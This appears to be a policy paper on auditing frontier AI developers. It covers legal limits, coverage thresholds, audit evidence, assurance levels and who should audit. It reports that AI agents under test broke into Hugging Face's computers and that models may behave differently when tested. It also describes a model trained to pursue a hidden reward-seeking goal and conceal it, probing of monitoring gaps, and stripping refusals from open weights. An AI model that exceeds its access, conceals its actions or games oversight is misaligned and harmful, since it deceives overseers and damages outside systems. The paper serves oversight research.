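A developer's strongest objections would concern what happens to its information after the regulator obtains it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to the government's use and disclosure of safety data it had submitted to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality. It had no such claim for data submitted later, because it knew the new terms and had accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its pesticides.

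An AI regulator could therefore collect secret material, but it should state in advance which findings investors or the public will see. If it promised secrecy and then published a developer's training methods, taxpayers might have to compensate the developer. A government also cannot call every permission a benefit and attach any terms it likes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said that selling produce across state lines was not a special government benefit of the kind Monsanto had received. A developer could make a similar argument about selling shares.

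The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. xAI is invoking that limit to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest but the suit important for the constitutional arguments it previews.

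In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose a model. Under the test he applied, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to.

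The trade-secret ruling was also provisional. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a better-supported claim might still succeed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would have to explain why its position was different.

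xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief to the appeals court, which argues that the public needs more information about these systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

An audit should be easier to defend than public disclosure, because the company mostly shows existing records to an auditor, who then writes the conclusion. Requiring managers to give opinions would be harder to defend. In 2024 the same appeals court upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because it saw the reports as compelled opinion. A duty to state when a model was tested would be safer than a duty to predict what the model might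 do to society.

A funding condition would also need fair procedures. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the licensing of models and concludes that free-speech law may give models some protection without ruling out regulation. The paper also advises the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. It would be sensible to do the same for clearance to raise money, so that a company knows when officials must give it notice and a hearing before withdrawing that clearance.

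### Deciding who is covered

A regulator with these powers still needs a rule for which companies to use them on. Legislators have mostly relied on computing power, or compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which Mondaq says is ten times the European Union's figure. Compute is popular because more of it has usually produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

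A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights in use and by the number of text fragments in training. For example, a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion fragments, needs about 9 × 10^25 operations:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is just under California's threshold. If the developer then used another 20 percent in further training, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26, just over the threshold. California counts that later training, so developers can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

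A compute threshold can still miss a dangerous model. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and obtain much of its ability with far less compute. A specialized model for designing viruses might be dangerous even if it was trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. A threshold can also catch a harmless model whose developer wasted compute on poor data. Regular revision helps, and California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

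Revenue thresholds spare universities and small firms the cost of an audit. In California, the heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. But revenue measures past sales, and a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it sells anything. A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong company. A supermarket chain that made trivial changes to a large open model to answer customers' questions could exceed both the revenue and training-compute thresholds if the law counted the model's original training.

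Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits company audits and avoids a new dispute over each model. "Large" still needs a definition, and annual spending on AI research and compute would be a better measure than revenue, because it would cover a start-up that has no sales yet but exclude a supermarket chain that spends little on AI. A law tied to fundraising could also use the amount a developer was raising.

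### Copies, foreign developers and government models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After publication, a regulator can still audit the company's records and its next model, but it can't audit or withdraw the copies on thousands of private machines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one of three reasons frontier models are hard to regulate. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals at very low cost by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. So an auditor has to examine an open-weight model before release, and should test it with its safeguards removed.

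Foreign developers are also difficult to reach. A US agency can subpoena a foreign company's American office, but it has little power over a company with no staff, property or sales in the country. A company that stores its data in China may be unable to cooperate even if it wants to, because Chinese law forbids giving that data to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

The threat of losing access to American investors has overcome this kind of obstacle before. For more than a decade, China kept PCAOB inspectors from fully examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually bar those companies' shares from American markets if inspections remained blocked, and in December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access. This is probably the best precedent for a funding condition on foreign AI developers,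 though such a condition would not affect a developer that could raise all its money at home.

A government might also train a frontier model itself. Stein and colleagues assume that developers are private, and most of the law above concerns the state's power over companies. An AI regulator might struggle to audit a model trained inside a defense agency because it lacked security clearance or answered to the same president as the agency. There would also be no investors to impose an audit condition, so the closest equivalent would be for Congress to withhold money until an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, had reported on the model.

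### Cloud providers as a second source

To check a developer's account of a training run, an auditor could turn to the cloud provider that rented out the chips, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The law probably allows this for basic records. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, Lu (2025) expects courts to find that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect usage and payment records, because customers give that information to the provider voluntarily. She expects courts to protect encrypted training data, because customers have taken steps to keep it private. Some cloud services are also built so that the provider can't read what a customer is processing.

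Lu also distinguishes between reporting and searching. Courts have accepted laws that require online companies to report child abuse images they find, partly because those laws don't order them to search. If Congress ordered cloud providers to search customers' data for dangerous models, courts might treat them as government agents and apply the limits on government searches. A duty to judge whether a model could help criminals would also raise a free-speech problem, since it calls for an opinion. A draft rule in 2024 would have required American providers to report foreign customers' training of large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind it in 2025.

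The law on records held by technology companies is still developing. In 2026 the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about warrants that make a company search all its users' location data for devices near a crime scene, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). A broad ruling could also affect lists of training runs, although these are much less private than location data.

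Cloud records can show that a large training run took place but not what the model can do. Google also trains models in its own data centers, so its cloud division can't independently verify its AI work.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a large developer has $8 billion in revenue, keeps its weights private and trains on rented machines. An employee tells the regulator that staff used a new model for six weeks before anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. The regulator subpoenas the access logs and test records. The company objects that the demand is too broad, and a judge narrows it to three months. The logs show first use on 2 March and the first test on 14 April. The cloud provider's records show that training ended on 27 February, which makes it harder for the company to claim that the model did not exist until April. The regulator can publish these dates without revealing anything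 about the model's design.

Suppose a laboratory has $60 million in revenue, has raised $900 million from investors, and trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under thresholds like California's, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so a regulator whose powers began at $500 million in revenue could not audit it. The laboratory publishes the weights, and 40,000 people download them in the first week. A month later, an outside researcher finds that the model gives reliable help with a biological weapon. The laboratory can warn people and change its next model, but it can't recall the copies. A rule based on spending or on the size of the funding round would have allowed an audit before the laboratory published the weights.

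Finally, suppose one of those 40,000 people is a man who rents eight chips for a weekend and removes the model's refusals. He uses about 5 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, and his rental looks like thousands of harmless ones. A carelessly drafted law might still cover him if it added the original training to his own. He has no investors, safety framework or compliance staff, so a company auditor would have nothing to examine. The Constitution also protects him more than it protects the laboratory. Police would generally need a warrant to search his home for evidence of a crime, with good reason to expect to find it. If they ordered him to hand over his files instead, he could argue, as Braswell could not, that producing them would incriminate him. Prosecutors could pursue him if he used the model to commit a crime, but audits would have to take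 place earlier, at the laboratory.

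## What auditors can inspect, and how

An auditor inside a frontier developer can examine the model and the records staff left while building and using it, and can interview the people who made the decisions. No single source is enough, because an auditor can't tell from testing a model who has been using it, or from reading a policy whether anyone followed it.

| Object | What an auditor can learn | Access needed | What could leak |
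|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do without safeguards, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Permission to run and alter the model on the company's machines | The model itself |
| Training data and logs | What the model learned from, and which behavior the developer rewarded | Search tools for the data, and the logs | Training methods and personal information |
| Computing records | Whether the company trained models it did not disclose | Records of chip use, and cloud invoices | Research plans |
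| Unpublished test results | Whether the company published only its best results | All results, and the means to rerun some tests | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Internal deployment | Which models staff use, since when, and with what permissions | Usage logs and permission settings | Unreleased products |
| Security | Who could steal or alter the weights, and whether anyone would notice | Access lists, results of break-in tests, site visits | Weaknesses a thief could use |
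| Incident logs | What has gone wrong, and how quickly staff reacted | The logs and the underlying transcripts | Customer data and methods of attack |
| Minutes of safety decisions | Who accepted a risk, and what they knew | Minutes, approvals and exceptions | Business plans and legal advice |
| Staff interviews | Whether daily practice matches the written rules | Private talks with staff the auditor chooses | The names of internal critics |

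### The model and its training

Auditors seldom need their own copy of the weights, because they can run the model on the company's computers. But they need to know that the model they tested is the one people use. They can check this by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the deployed weights. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in a file changes. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit. This changes how the system behaves even though the weights stay the same, so auditors have to record the settings as well.

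Auditors can use training data to check a developer's claims about what it left out. If a developer says it removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses, an auditor can search the data for them without taking the data away. The training logs record which answers the developer rewarded, and may explain bad behavior in the model that testers would otherwise notice only by luck.

Computing records help an auditor find models that are missing from the company's list. Suppose a hypothetical developer's records show 50,000 chips busy for 60 days on work that matches no disclosed training run. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is:

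50,000 × (5.2 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 10^26 operations

That is enough to train a model at California's threshold, so the auditor would ask what the chips were doing. The developer might have been using them legitimately for other work, such as serving customers or running small experiments. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors to take most claims about computing power on trust in the less demanding audits.

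### Test results, internal use and incidents

A developer's published results may be accurate but out of date. When Anthropic released its model Haiku 5.5, it estimated in the accompanying document that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later used the same kind of index and got 1.9, because METR could include results from models that Anthropic had not released.

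The same assessment showed how much internal deployment a product test can miss. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models, whose training had ended between July and October 2026. An auditor who examined only products about to go on sale might not have learned of them.

Developers usually run monitoring software over their internal agents, and an auditor can test it by trying to get past it. In the autumn, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, they found several new weaknesses, as a METR staff member had at Anthropic in March. A leaked list of monitoring gaps would be useful to an intruder and perhaps to a misbehaving model, so the auditor should normally let the company repair a gap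 before describing it.

Security audits need to go beyond the public product. A company may secure the service its customers use but leave its training machines exposed, and a thief who takes the model's weights can run it without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

An incident log contains only what the company noticed. After its models reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It still didn't find one January incident until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A short log may mean that little went wrong or that nobody looked. An auditor can distinguish the two by searching some raw transcripts and checking whether any incidents there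 appear in the log.

### Minutes and interviews

Minutes are useful mostly because they record when decisions were made and who objected. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a committee to approve each release. The minutes show that the committee approved a model two days after customers began using it, and that one member had asked for another week of tests. The auditor has found a clear violation of the framework and knows whom to interview.

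Interviews can uncover informal practice, such as a manager who approves every exception without reading it, but they can also mislead. In casual polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviews are more useful for learning which records to request than for measuring anything. They also work better in private, since few employees will criticize a manager who is in the room.

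### How many records to check

Auditors can sample a developer's records much as they sample a company's invoices. Suppose 5 percent of a developer's internal deployments broke its rule that staff must test a model before using it. A deployment picked at random then has a 95 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 59 random picks are all clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

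The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. For a different violation rate *p*, the auditor needs to sample ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) records, rounded up, for the same chance. That is 14 records if 20 percent broke the rule and 299 if 1 percent did.

Checking 59 records is a modest amount of work, but a random sample of that size can easily miss rare violations, which may be the worst ones. If a developer had 200 deployments and three broke the rule, the sample would miss all three about 35 percent of the time. With so few deployments, the auditor should check them all, at least for something as simple as whether a test came before first use.

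The calculation also assumes that the list is complete. If staff left improper deployments off it, no sample drawn from the list will find them. The auditor needs a second list that the same people did not write, such as computing records or access logs, and should check that some of its entries also appear in the first.

### Queries, internals and documents

An auditor with query access sends requests to a model and reads its replies, as a customer would, though often with higher limits and with safeguards switched off. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 mainly this way before Anthropic released the model in September. It had ten business days and used five tasks to judge how much the model could speed up AI research. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

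Query access protects the developer's secrets best, but auditors see only how the model responds to the requests they thought to send. A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* reports that Anthropic's own share prospectus mentions this risk.

With access to internals, an auditor can see the probabilities the model gave to replies it did not choose, examine the numbers it computes internally, or train it further to bring out an ability. People in the field call query access "black-box", full access to internals "white-box", and anything between "gray-box". White-box access gives an auditor more ways to find a hidden ability, but researchers still understand only part of what those internal numbers mean.

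Auditors check claims about the company mainly through documents and people. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, the evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff. One respondent had never directly answered whether the model was likely to become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, a gap that querying the model would not have revealed. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in the published report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

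Outside evaluators often get too little of all this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access, but they point out that it does not define the term. An audit law would have to be more exact, or each developer would interpret the word for itself.

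### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the value of deeper access by training a model to have a secret aim and asking other researchers to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught their model that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to seek those higher scores even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal that it was doing so.

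Four teams had up to three days to find the model's hidden aim. They knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find it.

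The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but the experiment was very small, with only four teams. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data was probably unusually helpful, because it included documents that directly described the reward models' preferences. A real developer that accidentally gave its model a bad goal would be unlikely to have documents explaining it.

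Later work makes the case for internals less clear. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that the model will not admit to when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often it identified the behavior. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied queries. It also found behaviors more easily when the models had learned them from written documents, as in the 2025 exercise, than when they had learned them from examples of the behavior. Human experts might learn more from the internals than the AI investigator did. For now, though, a regulator that had to choose would probably do better to insist on training records and unrestricted queries than on access to the model's internal numbers.

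### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At each level, auditors get all the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit should detect | What it could miss |
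|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, sample logs, computing records, decision records, past incidents, interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, broken rules in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, and problems outside the sample |
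| AAL-3, high | Continuing for several years | Full internals of every model, and authority to examine any system, decision or person | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined company or state | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

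At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of querying the model produced no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They suggest that the leading companies might include any that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped that heavy investment could make both possible in 2027. AAL-4, the highest level, is meant for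 purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are about $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for a company that raises billions. The time engineers spend answering the auditors' questions may be a larger burden.

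The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion. A lawmaker could still write a level into an audit duty. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit reveals relatively little about a company as a whole and would not count as an audit in some other fields. A funding condition meant to inform investors about the company as a whole would therefore need to require at least AAL-2.

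### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research come to its premises to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the investigators could and couldn't see.

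The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including the raw working text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

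OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and shared about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a much wider set. To test the new set, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that the agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's activity. Any sample needs a check like this for missing records, and the investigators could do one because the messages came from a separate source.

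The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had misled it, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether the models tried to hide their actions. The agreement excluded how far the intrusion went, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Investors would probably have cared most about these excluded questions. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, decides for itself what to examine.

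OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR's staff also admitted to worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this worry had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about losing access.

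### METR at Anthropic

The six METR staff Anthropic admitted in October have much broader access. They can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

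Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, look at narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is in the highest tier. If Anthropic redacts part of an assessment, METR may say publicly that it disagrees, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

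The arrangement looks closest to AAL-2. It has the continuous presence of AAL-3, but not its full access to the models or its authority to look anywhere. Its main weakness may be the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about workload is fair. Sampling would help with routine records, but six people still can't follow every important decision as it happens.

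In a separate project at Anthropic, METR inspected important evidence that it was not allowed to publish. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

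Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He said this would increase the risk METR described. The argument is plausible, but readers can't judge it without seeing the evidence. A regulator could see the full version and decide whether each redaction was justified.

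### Keeping secrets during an audit

Developers object that every outsider with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. Auditors do attract attackers. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen a key to its account for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor holding the secrets of several frontier developers would be a more valuable target than METR was then, and might also unintentionally pass ideas from one client to another.

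The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to have auditors work at its offices on monitored company laptops, leave their notes in the building, and take away only their conclusions. Companies considering a merger already do something similar when they put sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system open only to people who have no part in decisions where the information would give them an unfair advantage. The auditor can also divide the work, so that the person who inspects the security of the weights never sees the training methods.

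Remote access takes more engineering. An auditor can log in to an isolated system from which it can't copy files, while the company records every command. A secure enclave offers more protection by using special hardware to keep data encrypted even from the people who operate the machine. The developer could load its model into the enclave, and the auditor its test questions. The auditor would see the results but not the model's weights, and the developer couldn't train the model to pass because it wouldn't see the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

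Auditors also need good security. METR (2026) says it consults outside security experts, reviews who has access to what, and tests its defenses at least once a year. An audit law could require such measures and punish auditors who leak.

With these precautions, a developer has good reason to control where an auditor works and what the auditor may take away, but only a weak reason to refuse to show the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, as financial auditors do when they decline to give an opinion. For example, if a developer refused to produce the test records for a model that its staff already used, the auditor would report that it could not confirm that anyone had tested the model.

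## Who should carry out the audit, and who should pay

Auditors who report that a developer withheld evidence may lose the developer as a client or not be invited back. Whether they report it anyway depends largely on who chose them, who pays them and who can punish them for a poor audit. A government could give the work to any of six kinds of auditor, or divide it among several. The table compares the six, based mostly on how similar bodies behave in other industries.

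| Auditor | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the company's systems best | Low, since the company controls its pay and careers | Nearly complete | Days | To the board; outsiders rarely see its findings |
| Agency staff | Strong on law and procedure, short of AI specialists | High toward the company, lower toward politicians | Wide, with legal force | Slow to hire and often slow to act | To legislators and courts |
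| Government-approved private auditor | Can pay market salaries | Low if the developer chooses it, higher if the regulator does | Whatever the law or contract grants | Weeks to months | Can lose its approval |
| Industry self-regulatory body | Can borrow members' staff | Limited, since members fund it and sit on its board | Wide, as a condition of membership | Quick to revise rules | To its members and a supervising agency |
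| Embedded evaluator | Specialist knowledge of models | Moderate, but needs the company's invitation | Close to an employee's, at best | Can follow events as they happen | Mostly its reputation |
| Insurer | Good at pricing familiar risks, new to AI | Pays for its mistakes, but wants to sell policies | What the company discloses to get cover | Usually once a year | To shareholders and insurance regulators |

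### Insiders, officials and evaluators

Internal auditors sometimes catch what outside auditors miss. At WorldCom in 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team found expenses that managers had disguised as investments, after Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts. The chief financial officer asked her to delay the work, but she could go directly to the board's audit committee. An AI developer's internal auditors would need the same access to the board.

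Insiders can know about a problem and still be unable to stop it. In a letter that relies on New York Times reporting, members of Congress say that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An outside auditor who read such internal warnings would know where to look first.

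Government officials are more independent of the company but usually know less about its technology. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants the US government to send in outside evaluators because he thinks it lacks the talent to do the work itself. He also expects departments to keep fighting over who controls AI policy, which could leave a new team in a department that has lost that control. Outside evaluators already know the companies' staff and customs, while he thinks engineers would stop talking if security officials joined their chat channels. He also considers it too intrusive to place officials inside private companies.

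The last of these reasons is the weakest, because American bank examiners have worked inside private banks for decades. The shortage of talent is a better reason, at least until the government pays specialist salaries. Leicht admits that evaluators who get on well with a company may go easy on it. He expects them to become tougher once the government guarantees their access, but he thinks the government will still need some staff of its own to oversee them.

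A self-regulatory body like the one Lawfare's paper recommends could also employ or appoint evaluators. Leicht suggests that developers agree on minimum standards through such a body, which would then appoint outside auditors to check whether developers meet them. He notes that many observers expect the body to be weak, with little power to enforce its rules and some members who are skeptical of safety work.

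### Regulatory markets

Lawmakers and advocates often call a government-approved private checker an independent verification organization, or IVO. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a broader version called "regulatory markets", in which private companies would develop and sell regulatory services for AI.

In such a market, the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives usable help with a weapon. Private firms devise ways to achieve and check those outcomes, and apply for a license. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed firm but can choose which one. The firms compete on price and methods. Officials check their results and withdraw the license of any firm that fails to maintain standards.

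Using private auditors would let specialists update their methods without waiting for a legislature. It would also attract private investment into a field with very few experts. But an audit firm could win business by being lenient. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight these organizations might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep large AI companies happy.

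The small number of developers makes this worse. If five developers divided their business among three licensed firms, at least one firm would have a single client, and any firm that lost a client would lose a large part of its income. An accounting firm with hundreds of listed clients risks a smaller share of its income when it upsets one.

Officials would also have trouble telling which licensed audit firms were lenient. In an industry with frequent small accidents, they could compare accident rates among each firm's clients. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, officials would have no such record until it was too late, so they would need government staff who understand frontier models to inspect the firms' work directly.

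Another of Hadfield's proposals could help build that staff. She wants developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose each model's size, the sources of its training data, and the tests they have run on it. The disclosures would stay confidential, and the officials who read them would gradually learn how the whole industry works. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

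### The case for large public teams

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to carry out the most sensitive model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would let private auditors, under public supervision, examine governance and security and test models through ordinary queries.

An audit can be divided into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. A government can do all three or only some of them. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies check the auditors.

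Besides the danger to outsiders, Stein and colleagues find three conditions associated with more public involvement: sensitive information, company claims that are expensive to check, and uncertain risks. Frontier AI meets all three. Public staff could also examine new models without being overwhelmed if only a few developers release a small number of them.

They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditing staff, as nuclear safety and medicine regulators do. They call this a rough first estimate, and it is based on the staffing of other regulators, which may not be the right size themselves. Still, dividing the work as they suggest would keep a developer's most dangerous secrets among fewer people and leave routine record checks to firms that already know how to do them.

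### Insurers as auditors

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, objects to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, it recommends that the law require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the resulting harm, whereas a lenient verifier collects its fee whether or not the developer causes any.

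Insurers already act as private regulators in other fields. According to the institute, also known as LawAI, they try to reduce risks so that they can offer cheaper policies and win customers. After selling a policy, they also save money on every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Dattani and Kvist co-founded an AI insurance company, so they have a stake in the argument.

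Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion a year and puts the chance of a full claim at 2 percent. Its expected loss is $20 million. If better security for the model's weights would cut that chance to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $10 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of several million dollars to a developer that made the change. It would then want to check that the developer had made it.

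CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers today can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and its insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. Insurers would probably have to hire AI auditors from the same small pool as everyone else.

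Catastrophes are a more basic problem, because an insurer never pays more than the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident costs the insurer an expected $10 million a year, and so does a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to prefer the first risk, although society does. Raising the limit helps only up to what insurers can pay, and a global disaster could bankrupt many of them at once.

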